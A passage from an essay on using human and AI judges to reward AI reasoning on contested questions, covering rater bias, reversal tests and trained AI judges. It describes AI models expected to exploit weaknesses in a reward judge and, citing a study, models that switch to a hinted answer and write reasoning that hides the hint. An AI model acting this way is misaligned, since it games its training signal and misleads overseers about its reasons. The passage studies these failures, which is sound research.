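The software estimates these numbers from the ratings, without asking anyone about politics. A note appears publicly only if its i_n is high. In the simple model of a judge, the product f_u × f_n corresponds to b × congeniality, and i_n corresponds to a × quality.

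Suppose that 80% of raters are on the left, and that they give essay A 0.9 while raters on the right give it 0.3. Both sides give essay B 0.7. A simple average favors A, 0.78 to 0.70. Now suppose that μ is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and the left and right viewpoints are +1 and −1. Essay A then has an i_n of 0.1 and an f_n of 0.3, while B has an i_n of 0.2 and an f_n of 0. B wins because its i_n is higher, even though 80% of raters prefer A.

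But essay A might be the accurate one. A true statement that one side rejects gets the same ratings as a slanted statement that only one side likes, so both get a low i_n. A model trained on this reward would learn to avoid saying anything that either side dislikes. A false statement that both sides like gets a high i_n. Rawls's requirement that competent judges agree likewise removes divided verdicts and keeps shared mistakes.

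### Testing the judges

Researchers can also measure b directly. They write two versions of an essay that cite the same kind of study and reason in the same way but reach opposite conclusions, then randomly assign half the judges on one side to each version. If the versions are equally good, the difference between their average scores is 2b. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 judges per version would be enough to measure b to within about 0.03. The developer could then drop the most biased groups or subtract the bias from their scores.

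In a well-known hiring experiment of this kind, which Irving and Askell cite, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with around 5,000 résumés, randomly giving them names that sounded white or African American. The name significantly changed the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell suggest adding a few steps of debate to see whether an argument that sounds obviously racist would lose. Researchers can run this test without knowing which applicants deserve a job, because most people agree that the name should make no difference.

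There is no such agreement about conclusions, and part of the difference in scores between the versions may come from a reasonable use of prior beliefs. Unlike a balanced panel, a reversal test can reveal a preference that every judge shares. If all the judges favor the essay concluding that a policy works, it will score higher than the reversed version. But they will probably regard this preference as knowledge, and the test can't prove them wrong. Many philosophical arguments also can't be reversed without becoming better or worse.

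Questions with known answers provide a different check. Irving and Askell want to start with debates in which the researchers know the truth and the judge doesn't. In their own informal trial, a layperson judging a debate about theoretical computer science misunderstood the question and so believed the debater who was lying. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. Without a known answer, her verdict would have looked as reliable as any other.

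Bentham's Bulldog describes a more ambitious version from Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligent AI systems that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions, and then trust the philosophical answers of whichever system does best in mathematics, science and forecasting. Bentham's Bulldog considers this perhaps the most promising plan but cautions that success in science may come from finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics may depend on starting from the right intuitions.

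In humans, bias on one political topic hardly predicts bias on another, so a judge who passes tests on mathematics, or even on climate change, may still be unfair about immigration. Questions with known answers are good for detecting a low a. To measure b on a political topic, though, developers need settled questions about that topic, such as forecasts of a new law's effects that they can check a few years later. Carlsmith points out that people never get this kind of feedback in ethics. They can observe which moral views become popular, but not whether those views are right. An answer key also contains the mistakes of the experts who wrote it.

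Developers can also control when judges learn which side they are on. Since people in Little and Nunnari's study seemed to read more selectively once they knew which side they would argue, judges should score an essay before they have to defend any position, and without seeing who wrote it. Cooper and colleagues do some of this by hiding the source of each critique and the other raters' first scores. But the raters wrote some of the critiques themselves and say it is often obvious when an AI model wrote one. They also report that their own long critiques are almost always strong, which may well be true, but it is hard to tell whether they are favoring their own work.

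Hiding labels can't remove a commitment that a judge made years ago. Many professional philosophers have published a defense of one side, and most adults have a view on abortion before they start reading. If all the judges share a commitment, they can score everything in the right order and still favor it.

### AI models as judges

Human judges are too slow to score the millions of answers that training requires, so a developer would probably have an AI model imitate them. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a first attempt, in which researchers trained an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to predict the expert ratings of critiques. On critiques it had not seen, the trained judge closed about half of the gap between the original model and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

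Most of the improvement came from rejecting bad critiques. On one set of test questions, the original model gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29% of the AI-written critiques that the expert considered nearly worthless, and to 10% of equally bad critiques written by people. After training, it gave none of them such a score. The gains persisted on reworded critiques, so the model had not simply memorized their wording.

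The researchers describe this as a step toward reward models for philosophy and similar subjects, and they expect AI models to find and exploit weaknesses in the judge. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay writes that human evaluations also do not seem safe against an optimizer of superhuman ability. A judge's preference for conclusions it agrees with would be easy to exploit, because changing an essay's conclusion takes less work than improving its argument.

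AI judges might be better than people if they had no side to defend. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four political experiments from 2013 to 2016 with ten AI models. In one original experiment, people who expected to justify their party affiliation agreed more with their party about an energy law. The researchers gave the models the same texts and questions, and did not ask them to play a particular person in the main tests. Across the conditions of each experiment, no model's average opinions had a strong positive correlation with those of the human participants.

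This is weak evidence that the models are impartial. A reminder of one's party can hardly have its usual effect on a model that has no party. A model with a fixed lean could also fail to reproduce the human pattern by giving similarly slanted answers in every condition. Pate and colleagues cite other research showing that AI models tend to lean left and to prefer text they wrote themselves. Seven of the ten models tested also gave too few answers in at least one experiment, so the comparison omits many questions on which they might have shown a bias.

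The study also found an inconsistency in the models that is unrelated to motives. In two of the experiments, participants rated a policy and the arguments for and against it. People's average opinions of the policy closely followed their ratings of the arguments, with rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. For o3-mini, the most consistent model across both experiments, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.66. If a model's opinion of a policy doesn't follow from its ratings of the arguments, a developer who checks only those ratings may miss a bias in the opinion.

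AI models can also rationalize. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favors answer A. The models often switched to the hinted answer and then wrote reasoning that supported it without mentioning the hint. They did this more on common-sense questions than on algebra, where a calculation can show that the hint is wrong. Hints worked best when the researchers made it look as though the model had already given the hinted answer and asked it to explain.

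Mirtaheri and Belkin call this motivated reasoning, but they define it only by the switch. The experiment doesn't show that a model wanted the answer to be true, and following an expert can be sensible. The missing acknowledgment is worrying because someone reading the explanation would think the model chose its answer because of the argument. If an AI judge picks up from its instructions which conclusion a developer hopes for, its written reasons may not reveal this.

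A model's internal activity might reveal when a hint has switched its answer. The researchers trained a detector on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Before a model had written any reasoning, the detector predicted a switch about as well as another AI model that read the finished reasoning. When applied at the end of the reasoning, the detector did better than the other model. Developers could use a detector like this to discard suspect verdicts, but they would have to know which hints to train it on. If a bias affected every verdict, they would also have no unbiased answer for comparison.

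Reversal tests are easy to run on AI judges, since a developer can show the same model both versions of an essay thousands of times and it won't remember one version when it judges the other. Comparing different models is less informative, because models trained on the same people's ratings could converge on what those people already believed just as easily as on the truth. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that convergence among several AI models is a sign that they are finding the truth, which it would be if they had learned independently.
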